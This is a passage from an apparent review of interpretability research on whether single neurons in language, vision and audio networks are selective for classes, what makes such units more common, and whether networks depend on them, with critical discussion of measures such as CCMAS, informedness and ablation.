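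Some universal neurons responded only to a token's position in the text, not to a class or a meaning. Most had a clear interpretation and were strongly active only occasionally. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word, while others responded to plurals, medical text or places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responded most to the letter on its own and more weakly to tokens that began with it. These neurons resemble the letter units of Bowers and colleagues, but detecting a single letter is easy in GPT-2 because each letter is itself a token.

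Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. This is only partial evidence, because a neuron can be selective in one network even if another network represents the same feature differently.

Nandan and colleagues also found that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas silencing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that about 94 per cent of the neurons hardly matter, which is hard to believe. The result would be more plausible if the comparison group had been a sample of equal size, but the paper describes it as all the non-universal neurons.

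### Does selectivity increase with model size?

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for shared neurons in much larger models, and in models with different designs and training data. They ran the same inputs through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They called two neurons "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's closest match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, but it produced few matches in untrained networks.

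The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The vision models were DINOv2, Pixio and OpenCLIP, with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. OpenCLIP is an open counterpart of the CLIP networks in which OpenAI found multimodal neurons. The researchers used 50,000 generated pictures to match each vision model with an image generator.

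In both domains, the number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the number of neurons N:

Rosetta neurons = c × N^α, with α between about .5 and .7

At an α of .6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60 per cent. The curves fit the data very closely, but each is based on only three to six model sizes. DINOv3 did not follow the pattern, perhaps because its training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

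To measure selectivity in language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the vector for every token the model can predict. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have values far from the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

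This score measures which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely, not which inputs activate it. It is also higher for neurons that affect fewer tokens. A neuron whose weights align equally with 50 out of 50,000 tokens, and not at all with the others, has an excess kurtosis of about 995. One that aligns in the same way with a tenth of the vocabulary, as a French neuron might, scores only about 5. The averages also combine all layers. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons affecting a few particular tokens become common in the second half of a network, so part of the trend could come from changes in which layers contain the Rosetta neurons.

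For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked if one visual feature explained them all. As OpenCLIP grew, the share of Rosetta neurons that passed this test rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's descriptions had some predictive value, since it could use them to pick out strongly activating images from a new set with 79 per cent accuracy. But this task was easy because the set contained only images with very high activations and images with activations in the bottom half. A texture also counted as a single feature, so the results do not measure selectivity for objects or classes.

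Dravid and colleagues call this divergence "polarization" and explain it by limited capacity. In their model, the importance of features falls with rank r as r^−β, where β is greater than 1. The network divides a budget proportional to N among the features. A feature's share, s, measures how far one neuron carries that feature without interference from others. If each addition to s helps less than the last (the benefit is the feature's importance times log(1 + s)), the best division is:

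s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cut-off r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A larger network therefore isolates more features, and the most important ones more cleanly, but the number of isolated features grows more slowly than N. The observed values of α would require β between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody measured β separately, so these values do not test the theory. The increase in selectivity is better evidence, because the theory predicts it for any β above 1.

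If this account is right, average selectivity could fall as networks grow, even while their most selective neurons become more selective. The vision results suggest this, because the neurons that became less interpretable make up a growing majority.

The strongest evidence of selectivity in a single neuron comes from a test on computer code. Dravid and colleagues chose a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They ranked functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation and selected as much code from the top as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection matched the JavaScript with an F1 of .98, compared with .06 for a random selection. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored only .09. The researchers chose both neurons using other data, so the .98 is not a result of selecting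 the neuron on the test set. However, one pair of neurons cannot establish a general difference between Rosetta and non-Rosetta neurons.

### Neurons shared by classical music and jazz

Transformers for sound also have neurons that respond more to some classes than others. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied two Vision Transformers, a design first used for images. Both had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. One was trained on unlabelled audio to predict hidden parts of recordings, and the other was trained on labelled sounds.

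For each neuron, Kawamura and colleagues calculated the share of recordings in each class that produced a positive activation, and then the entropy of these shares across classes. They discarded the 5 per cent of neurons with the least activation, kept the 1 or 2 per cent with the lowest entropy, and from these chose neurons that were active for a large share of a class. The last step is needed because entropy does not reflect how many members of a class fail to activate a neuron. Some neurons would pass these percentage cut-offs in any network, and they report no results from an untrained network for comparison.

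Across eight datasets, the network trained without labels averaged 102 class-specific neurons per class, and the network trained with labels averaged 55. In 2017, Network Dissection had found the opposite for objects, with more selective units in networks trained with labels. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the audio researchers tested both networks on tasks that neither had been trained on. One neuron can also count for several classes, so the higher average may partly reflect more neurons being shared between classes.

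Classical music and jazz, for example, had 26 neurons in common. When the researchers set these to zero, accuracy improved for country and pop. Setting 26 random neurons to zero had no effect. The intact network had classified classical and jazz perfectly, and the researchers mention no loss for either. The shared neurons evidently affected the classifications, but gains in other genres are weak evidence that the network needed these neurons to recognise classical or jazz.

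The result was clearer in a second test, where silencing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech reduced accuracy for those two emotions and changed it little for the others. Silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The random neurons were an imperfect control, because the selection had favoured neurons that were often active for the two emotions. Silencing the 22 selected neurons therefore probably removed more activity than silencing random ones.

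### Changing the neurons for a personality trait

Harada and Hamada ranked neurons by average precision on questionnaire statements about five personality traits. In Llama 3 8B, the highest-ranked neurons were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The highest-ranked neurons for different traits overlapped less than chance would predict, but the method encourages this, because if one trait's statements are at the top of a neuron's ranking, the other traits' statements must be lower.

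The researchers then raised the activations of the top 30 per cent of neurons for a chosen trait to near the highest values they had reached for it, and lowered those of the neurons for the statement's true trait. For some traits, doing this in layer 16 made a separate classifier, which read the model's internal state, switch to the chosen trait in more than 80 per cent of cases. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's own answers. Changing neurons throughout the model succeeded in about 50 per cent of cases at best, and sometimes shifted the answer to extraversion instead of the intended trait.

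Altering 30 per cent of the neurons is a broad intervention, and Harada and Hamada report no comparison with random neurons. They also took the new activation values from the same statements they used in the test. The experiment is better evidence that many neurons together carry information about a trait than that any single neuron is dedicated to it.

### Comparison with convolutional and recurrent networks

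Most of these scores cannot be compared with those from older networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), for example, scores the units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by comparing average activations for ImageNet classes, as CCMAS does. CCMAS requires activations that are never negative, but neurons in many transformers can have slightly negative ones. Excess kurtosis is calculated from weights instead of activations, and a neuron can be universal without being selective for any class.

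Researchers measured both misses and false alarms for three units, which makes them fairer to compare. The table shows these results as informedness, again assuming that the sentiment unit's reviews and errors were split evenly between positive and negative.

| Unit | Class | Share of inputs in the class | Informedness | Precision above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AlexNet unit | Monarch butterflies | 0.17% | .91 | 2–4% |
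| Sentiment unit (LSTM) | Positive reviews | 50% | about .85 | about 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B neuron | JavaScript | about 6% | about .98 | about 98% |

Pythia's JavaScript neuron separates its class best, and its precision is not just a result of JavaScript being more common than monarchs. If monarchs had made up 6 per cent of the photographs, the AlexNet unit's precision could still have been as low as 41 per cent. But the tasks differ in difficulty. The JavaScript neuron was tested against only five other programming languages, using activations averaged over a whole function, whereas the AlexNet unit was tested against 999 other classes, using one activation per photograph. The table therefore does not show that transformers in general have more selective units.

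The order in which features appear is easier to compare. Rafegas and colleagues found that class-selective units in a convolutional network were concentrated in the deeper layers. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) found in *IRIS* that units selective for edge orientation in vision transformers became more common in early and middle layers during training, while deeper layers lost this selectivity as they came to represent meaning. The training objective affected this pattern more than any other factor they examined. The progression is partly similar in language models, where neurons that respond to single words are mostly in the first two layers and neurons that respond to contexts such as French text are mostly in the middle layers.

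## What makes selective units more or less common?

Two trained networks usually differ in several ways at once, such as their data, size and training time, so a difference in selectivity between them rarely has an obvious cause. The most useful experiments change one factor and keep the others fixed, but several of the best-known comparisons do not do this.

### Scene photographs and object photographs

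Bau and colleagues used network dissection to compare networks of the same design trained to recognise either objects in ImageNet or scenes in Places. Units in the scene networks matched more concepts. The proposed reason is that a scene contains several objects, so units that detect objects help a network to recognise it.

Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. Many of the labelled images in Broden come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs, so they resemble the scene networks' training data. Each concept is also counted only once, so 15 units for dogs add only one to an ImageNet network's total. But human raters had also found more object units in a scene network in 2014, so the measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

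Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the training data of a single network. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, then did the reverse with another. In each case, just over half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. In the network retrained on Places, a unit for white dogs came to match waterfalls, and two other dog units came to match horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the network retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog units. The number of distinct object concepts fell and then rose during retraining on Places, but slowly fell during retraining on ImageNet.

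Of the 117 units whose concept changed in the move to Places, 109 kept some resemblance to their old concept, most often in shape or texture. The labels changed along with the photographs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A ResNet-18 that learned from captions also developed many object units, so such units do not require a fixed list of classes.

### Regular and irregular classes

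Martin tested a more general property of the data, which he calls systematicity. A class is regular, or systematic, if its members resemble one another more than they resemble members of other classes. He measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which for his data runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern):

regularity = mean similarity within a class − mean similarity to other classes

His artificial datasets had ten classes of 50 inputs, and each input was a string of 500 numbers. He generated a prototype for each class and made its members by changing some of the prototype's numbers at random. Changing more numbers made the members less alike, and starting from related prototypes made the classes more alike. He trained 1,080 networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and every network learned its dataset perfectly. In the table, low similarity is about .5, medium .73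 and high .85.

| Similarity between classes | Similarity within classes | Mean maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | .81 |
| Low | Medium | .74 |
| Medium | High | .73 |
| High | High | .65 |
| Medium | Medium | .63 |
| Low | Low | .58 |

Martin goes too far in calling the last three kinds of dataset arbitrary on the grounds that the two similarities are about equal. In the binary version of the last kind, he flipped 175 of each prototype's 500 bits, so a member still agreed with its own prototype on 325 bits, compared with about 250 for another class's prototype. Members of the same class therefore shared a weak pattern, which they would not in an arbitrary class.

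In a second experiment, he varied regularity among the ten classes of a single dataset, so that the same network learned both regular and irregular classes. The most regular class was the best match for over a quarter of all units, compared with a tenth under an even split. Across the ten classes, regularity correlated with mean selectivity at .99. In one network with nine active hidden units, four classes were not the best match for any unit, yet the network classified all their members correctly.

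Martin then altered MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, in two ways. He made classes less regular by shuffling the labels among two, five or eight of the digits, and more regular by adding four bright pixels at the top edge of each image, in a position unique to its class. The table shows mean maximum informedness. The starting values differ because he used 60,000 images for the first change and 10,000 for the second.

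| Number of classes changed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | .50 | .45 | .42 | .29 | – |
| Added pixels | .52 | .57 | .60 | .57 | .55 |

Shuffling had the larger effect, but the result is harder to interpret. Martin scored units against the new labels, so a unit that still responded to handwritten 3s would count as unselective. Many of the networks also failed to learn the task. With eight shuffled classes, networks of 500 units reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data, while those of 100 and 48 units reached only 45 and 34 per cent. The averages combine all three sizes.

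The added pixels avoid both problems, since the labels stayed the same and every network reached 100 per cent. However, selectivity peaked when five classes had the pixels and then declined, which Martin could not explain. One possible reason is that shorter training cancelled part of the gain. Martin stopped training once the error was small enough, and average training time fell from 701 passes through the data to 281 as more classes received the pixels. Gale and colleagues had found more local codes with longer training.

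Although the added pixels were a perfect cue for the classes that had them, only 12 of 30,231 units completely separated one class from the rest. All 12 were selective for one of those classes.

### Why the result was unexpected

Earlier researchers had predicted the opposite or found no effect. Irregular tasks seemed to need more selective units because distributed codes generalize too readily. Martin cites Farah and Wallace's 1992 proposal that the brain uses selective groups of neurons to connect words with their meanings, because the pairing is largely arbitrary. He also reads Morcos and colleagues as predicting more selectivity for arbitrary tasks. Vankov and Bowers varied regularity and found no selective units in any condition, but their B-sel threshold was too high to detect smaller changes.

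The predictions may rest on a confusion between selectivity for classes and selectivity for single items. In Martin's second experiment, units whose best match was one of the most irregular classes were active for less than a quarter of all inputs, while units whose best match was a regular class were active for over 80 per cent. The units for irregular classes responded to few inputs, as the older theories would suggest, but their informedness was low because they missed most members of their own class.

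Martin says his first experiment also broadly agrees with the claim that irregular tasks produce sparser activity, but its activity was sparser for the most regular datasets. The average unit was active for 83 per cent of inputs in those datasets and for 87 to 89 per cent in the three least regular kinds. Regular classes raised class selectivity in all four experiments, but their effect on sparsity was inconsistent.

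### Depth, width and activation function

Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more interpretable units, because ResNet matched the most concepts and AlexNet the fewest. The ranking of the other networks does not fit this explanation well. DenseNet-161 has more layers than ResNet-152, and GoogLeNet has more than VGG-16, but each matched fewer concepts than the shallower network. The networks also differ in how their layers are connected and how many units the last layer has. Comparing layers within one network gives clearer evidence that later layers are more selective, but it does not show that adding layers would make a network more selective.

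To test width, Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and trained the network on scenes. The wider layer matched many more concepts, although accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. But they also removed the fully connected layers and averaged each unit's activation over the whole image before the final classification, and either change could have affected the units.

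They then changed only the layer's width, increasing it to 1,024 and 2,048 units, but the number of distinct concepts did not rise significantly. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more may not help it classify scenes. The size of their concept list cannot be the limit, because other networks matched more of it.

In fully connected networks and transformers, the effect of network size depends on whether one counts selective units or calculates their share of all units. The effect of the activation function remains largely untested, because Martin's ReLU and sigmoid networks were trained on different mixtures of datasets.

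### Batch normalization and dropout

Batch normalization rescales each unit's values during training to give them a standard mean and spread over the current batch of examples. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but the network's units matched far fewer concepts. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the ordinary network's units matched similar numbers of concepts in three repeats from different starting weights.

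They suggest that normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. Zhou and colleagues found that such a rotation had little effect on accuracy. When they randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without rotation.

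This shows that the task does not force a network to put concepts in single units, but it does not show that batch normalization causes a rotation. Batch normalization and the ReLU function that follows it both act on each unit separately, so the axes still matter. ResNet also includes batch normalization, yet it matched the most concepts of any design. Either the effect is specific to networks like AlexNet, or other features of ResNet more than offset it.

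The effect of dropout seems to depend on where researchers apply it. AlexNet normally uses dropout in its fully connected layers, and Bau and colleagues found that its last convolutional layer had more object units but fewer texture units with dropout than without it. In the small networks of Gale and colleagues, high dropout rates also increased the number of local codes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied dropout to the last convolutional layer. They removed units one at a time and recorded, for each unit, the largest fall in accuracy for any single class. By this measure, both dropout and batch normalization reduced the class information in individual units. However, dropout encourages several units to become selective for the same class, and removing one of them would do little harm even if it was highly selective.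 The measure therefore cannot distinguish a layer with such duplicates from a layer of unselective units.

### Training time

Object and part units began to appear in the scene-trained AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through its 2.4 million photographs. The full training run was 30 times as long. Some units settled earlier, including one that already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446.

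Other units changed which concept they matched. Two first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other airplanes. Bau and colleagues found no general progression from one kind of concept to another, such as from textures to objects.

Network Dissection reports only the concept with the highest overlap, so a gradual shift can look abrupt when a unit's label changes. Cars usually appear on roads and airplanes often on runways, so a unit could respond to both the object and its setting for some time before its label changed. Label changes during fine-tuning are ambiguous in the same way, and some units switched labels several times before settling on one.

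### Adversarial examples and distorted images

Training a network on adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause errors) makes it harder to fool. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The robust networks relied more on shape, and their features were simpler and more generic. Networks trained on images without their normal textures also showed both tendencies.

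A unit that responds to a generic feature, such as a smooth edge, is useful for many classes, so these results suggest lower class selectivity. But a unit that responds to a simple feature can still separate one class well if no other class has that feature, as with the four pixels added to Martin's images.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured selectivity directly and also controlled it. They used the training objective from their earlier work:

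loss = classification error − α × mean CCMAS

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalizes them. With a negative α, networks were more robust to ordinary distortions such as blur and noise. In one comparison, accuracy on distorted images rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent. But these networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and more selective networks were less vulnerable.

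Training on adversarial examples need not make units more selective, because a network can become robust in other ways. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether training for robustness to ordinary distortions changes selectivity. When they trained networks with AugMix, a method that mixes several distorted versions of each training image, mean CCMAS fell. It fell about as much as with an α of −.1 or −.2, a mild penalty compared with the −2 that gave the best accuracy on distorted images.

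### Selective units without training

In 2021, Baek and colleagues reported face-selective units in an image network with random weights, and Kim and colleagues reported units in such a network that preferred particular numbers of dots. Both groups selected units with significance tests, which a unit can pass even if it separates the classes poorly. Suppose a unit's activations for faces and for other images follow bell curves of equal width, with means half a standard deviation apart. With 200 images of each kind, the difference would be highly significant, but the unit's maximum informedness would be only about .20.

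Random weights can produce selective units because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations, as they did in Martin's untrained recurrent networks. Regular classes should therefore have more selective units even before training, but Martin's four experiments measured only trained networks.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the difference in selectivity between his datasets existed before training. A unit with random weights would have a maximum informedness of around .7 on the most regular of his binary datasets, and less than .3 on the least regular. After training, the averages for those two kinds of dataset, over all types of data, were .81 and .58. If the estimate is right, training added most to selectivity where the classes were least regular.

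Finding a selective unit in a trained network therefore does not show that training on the task produced it. Measuring the untrained network in the same way provides a comparison. Le and colleagues did this and found that training had clearly improved the best face unit. But in Martin's recurrent networks with large starting weights, most of the selective units he counted could have been there before training.

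### Causes and correlations

The strongest evidence of causation is for class regularity, batch normalization, dropout and AugMix training, because researchers varied these while keeping the network's design the same. For batch normalization and dropout, however, that evidence comes mainly from AlexNet. The comparisons of scenes and objects changed both the photographs and the labels, and the clearest increase with width came from networks that were also changed in other ways. The evidence for depth and activation function consists only of correlations across networks that also differed in other ways.

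Leavitt and Morcos call batch normalization and dropout indirect ways of changing selectivity because they also alter other properties of a network. Their own training objective changes selectivity directly. In a ResNet-20 trained on small photographs, it reduced mean CCMAS by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, without changes to the data or the network's design.

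## Do networks depend on their selective units?

If a network trained with a penalty on class selectivity classifies as well as one trained without the penalty, it did not need the selectivity that the penalty removed. Selectivity scores measure whether a unit's activation predicts the class, which is a different question. A unit can predict the class even if the trained network doesn't use it, perhaps because its outgoing weights are tiny or because other units carry the same information. A trained network can also use a selective unit it didn't need to learn, since different training might have produced an equally accurate network without such a unit.

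Researchers test whether a trained network uses a unit by ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring the damage. In recurrent networks, removing either of two grammatical number units caused many errors, but removing the most selective letter unit caused none. To test whether a network needs to learn selective units, researchers must change how it is trained. They have tried both methods on image classifiers.

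### Removing units one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared units' selectivity with their importance in three networks: an MLP trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They calculated each unit's CCMAS, fixed its activation at zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

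In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only .095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −.428, so removing a more selective unit generally did less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Depth explains part of the negative correlation. In all three networks, removing units from early layers did more damage, and in both CNNs those units were less selective. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers analysed each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately, they found a negative relationship mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones.

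The choice of CCMAS may also have contributed, since a mostly silent unit can get a high CCMAS score. Removing such a unit changes the network's response to only a few images, so the unit will also look unimportant. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues found similar results with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation gives about the class and is low for such units.

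Duplicate units are another difficulty, because removing one may do no harm even if the network depends on the group. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a later study confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether networks that generalize well depend less on individual units. They trained networks on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorizing the image, because the label has nothing to do with what the image shows. As they removed more and more units in random order, accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels.

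The pattern also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that generalized best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks trained with various settings, the correlation between resistance to unit removal and accuracy on new images was .914.

These experiments removed units regardless of their selectivity, so they don't directly test whether networks depend on selective units. Morcos and colleagues link selectivity to ablation resistance through batch normalization, which made networks more resistant to ablation and also lowered their CCMAS. They suggest from this that highly selective units may harm a network. But batch normalization also increased the mutual information between single units and the classes, so units were more informative about class while being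 less selective for any one class.

### Harm to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that total accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. If a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes can no longer recognise one of them, its total accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A unit could therefore be indispensable for its class even if removing it barely changes total accuracy.

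Researchers removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet or on the 365 kinds of scene in Places, and measured accuracy for every class separately. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced the scene-trained AlexNet's total accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the total loss. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and removing a wheel unit from an ImageNet network reduced accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part.

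In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, more than half of the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. No single unit in the three layers examined lowered total accuracy by as much as one point. The class figures are each unit's largest drop among 365 classes, which would look large by chance alone. But removing randomly chosen directions in activation space, instead of single units, generally produced a smaller largest drop, so the damage does depend on the units themselves.

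The two studies are compatible. In the scene-trained AlexNet, ablating units with a higher CCMAS did less damage to total accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the class each unit affected most. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. It also reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

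Zhou and colleagues then removed units in sequence, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy for that class by 28 per cent on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference. A class therefore depends heavily on a few of the layer's 256 units. But the researchers chose those units by their effect on accuracy rather than their selectivity, so the result does not show that the most selective units are the ones that matter.

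They tested that more directly by training a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class its removal would harm most. The classifier was right for 38 per cent of 512 units in networks it had not been trained on, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units. Some errors are understandable. For example, a unit that responds to beds is selective for a feature that youth hostels and bedrooms share.

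### The most selective class and the most damaged class

Zhou and colleagues correlated a unit's highest selectivity for any class with the largest drop in accuracy that removing the unit caused for any class. Martin noticed that these could be two different classes. For example, a unit might be most selective for cats, while removing it mostly harmed the recognition of trucks.

He trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It classified 76 per cent of 12,000 test images correctly. He removed each of its 704 hidden units in turn and recorded the fall in accuracy for each of the ten classes. Then he checked whether the class whose accuracy fell most was the one the unit was most selective for.

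The class a unit was most selective for was usually not the class it mattered most for. The two matched for 137 units (19 per cent) when selectivity was measured by CCMAS, 137 by maximum informedness, and 116 (16 per cent) by precision. Random matching would give about 70, so selectivity gave some indication of which class a unit mattered for.

However, this count treats all units equally, and most of them hardly mattered. The table gives averages for each layer.

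| Layer | Units | CCMAS | Maximum informedness | Fall in total accuracy | Largest fall for any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 | .20 | .21 | 1% | 7% |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 | .09 | .28 | 3% | 18% |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 | .10 | .27 | 0% | 6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 64 | .16 | .33 | 1% | 7% |
| Fully connected | 512 | .55 | .38 | 0% | 1% |

Nearly three quarters of the units are in the fully connected layer, where removing one reduced accuracy for the worst-affected class by about 1 per cent. That is roughly ten images, so chance could easily determine which class was worst affected. Thirteen of the 704 units were never active, so removing them could not have harmed any class. The match may have been better among the units whose removal substantially reduced accuracy.

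The table also shows how strongly depth affects the correlations. The fully connected layer is the most selective and the least sensitive to damage, while the second convolutional layer has the lowest CCMAS and is the most sensitive. Across the whole network, higher selectivity correlated with less damage to total accuracy, at .43 for CCMAS, .22 for precision and only .09 for maximum informedness. The difference between the measures fits the suspicion that CCMAS exaggerates the selectivity of units that are mostly silent.

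Martin also compared the largest fall in any class caused by removing each unit with that unit's selectivity for the same class. Removing more selective units did slightly more damage when selectivity was measured by maximum informedness (a correlation of .12) or precision (.08), but CCMAS showed no relationship. Because he pooled the layers, the large and insensitive fully connected layer could be hiding a stronger relationship in the other layers.

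In his network, the units whose removal did the most harm to one class also tended to be those whose removal did the most harm overall, with a correlation of .89. He concludes that these units serve many classes and that a large fall in accuracy for one class does not identify a specialist. The correlation is partly arithmetic, since each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of total accuracy, compared with 1/365 in the scene network. But he still found very few units that specialised in one class when he also took into account each class's share of the total loss.

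Martin notes that his largest fall in accuracy for a class, 77 per cent, is larger than the 50 per cent that Zhou and colleagues reported. The figures are not comparable, because his is a proportion of the images previously classified correctly and theirs is a difference in percentage points.

### Penalizing and rewarding selectivity

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it damages a network that has already learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training, using their objective in which a negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. They excluded the output layer, since its units have to be selective.

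They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and a ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For every value of α, they trained 20 networks from different starting weights. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity.

| Network | Mean CCMAS | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fell from .35 to .22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
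| ResNet-18 | Fell from .35 to .12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | Fell by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20 | Fell by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16 | Fell by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | Fell by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest reward tested, and in ResNet-18 accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at an α of 5. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that units had become permanently inactive. Strong rewards did this to some units in ResNet-20, but an activation function that prevents it did not restore accuracy. The second was that most units had stopped responding to most images, but when accuracy in ResNet-20 had already fallen by 5 per cent, most of its units still responded to over 80 per cent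 of them.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and can impair it. It is not surprising that extreme rewards for selectivity do harm, because an early layer of ResNet-18 has 64 units, and if each responded to only one class, the layer would not respond to most of the 200 classes. This does not explain why the smallest rewards also did harm.

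### Does a low CCMAS mean that units are unselective?

The penalty acts on CCMAS, which a network can lower without making its units worse at separating the classes. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 2 for its best class and 1 for the others, so its CCMAS is .33. If the network adds 10 to all the unit's activations, the means become 12 and 11 and CCMAS falls to .04. The ranking of the images and the unit's maximum informedness stay the same. The added constant need not affect the rest of the network, because batch normalization in the next layer subtracts it.

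Leavitt and Morcos provide some evidence that the networks did more than add a constant. Mean precision also fell under the penalty, and adding a constant cannot change precision, which depends only on which images activate a unit most. The units therefore became less selective by a second measure. Precision cannot fall by a factor of 20, though, because with ten equally common classes it cannot be below .1. The near-zero CCMAS does not show that single units lost nearly all class information.

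They also checked whether selectivity had moved from single units into combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the set of weighted combinations with the highest CCMAS. On average, this maximum was lower when the penalty was stronger, which suggests that the penalty suppressed selectivity instead of just relocating it. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength.

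That exception is important because class selectivity would be most useful to the output in later layers, but the exception is hard to interpret. Before calculating CCMAS for a combination, the researchers subtracted its lowest value, which would cancel any constant the network had added. The search could also pick single units unchanged. The stable maximum could therefore mean that selectivity had moved into combinations, or that it had stayed in single units with raised activations.

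Separate experiments on early and late layers also suggest that the conclusion holds better for early ones. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet-18 and had little or no effect in ResNet-20. Penalizing it in only the last three layers reduced accuracy in ResNet-20 and improved it in ResNet-18 by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was mild.

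A low average may also hide a few highly selective units. ResNet-18 performed as well with a mean CCMAS of .12 as it did without a penalty, but at that mean one unit in ten could score .8 if the others scored about .04. The network might then have kept the selective units that it used most. The lowest means in ResNet-20 are too low for this, and accuracy did fall there, although only slightly.

### Distorted images and deliberate attacks

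Selectivity may affect a network in ways that accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't measure. In their robustness study, Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks were more accurate on distorted images for all 15 types of distortion in ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet-20. The less selective ResNet-18 was also more accurate on undistorted images, but the results were similar after the researchers controlled for this.

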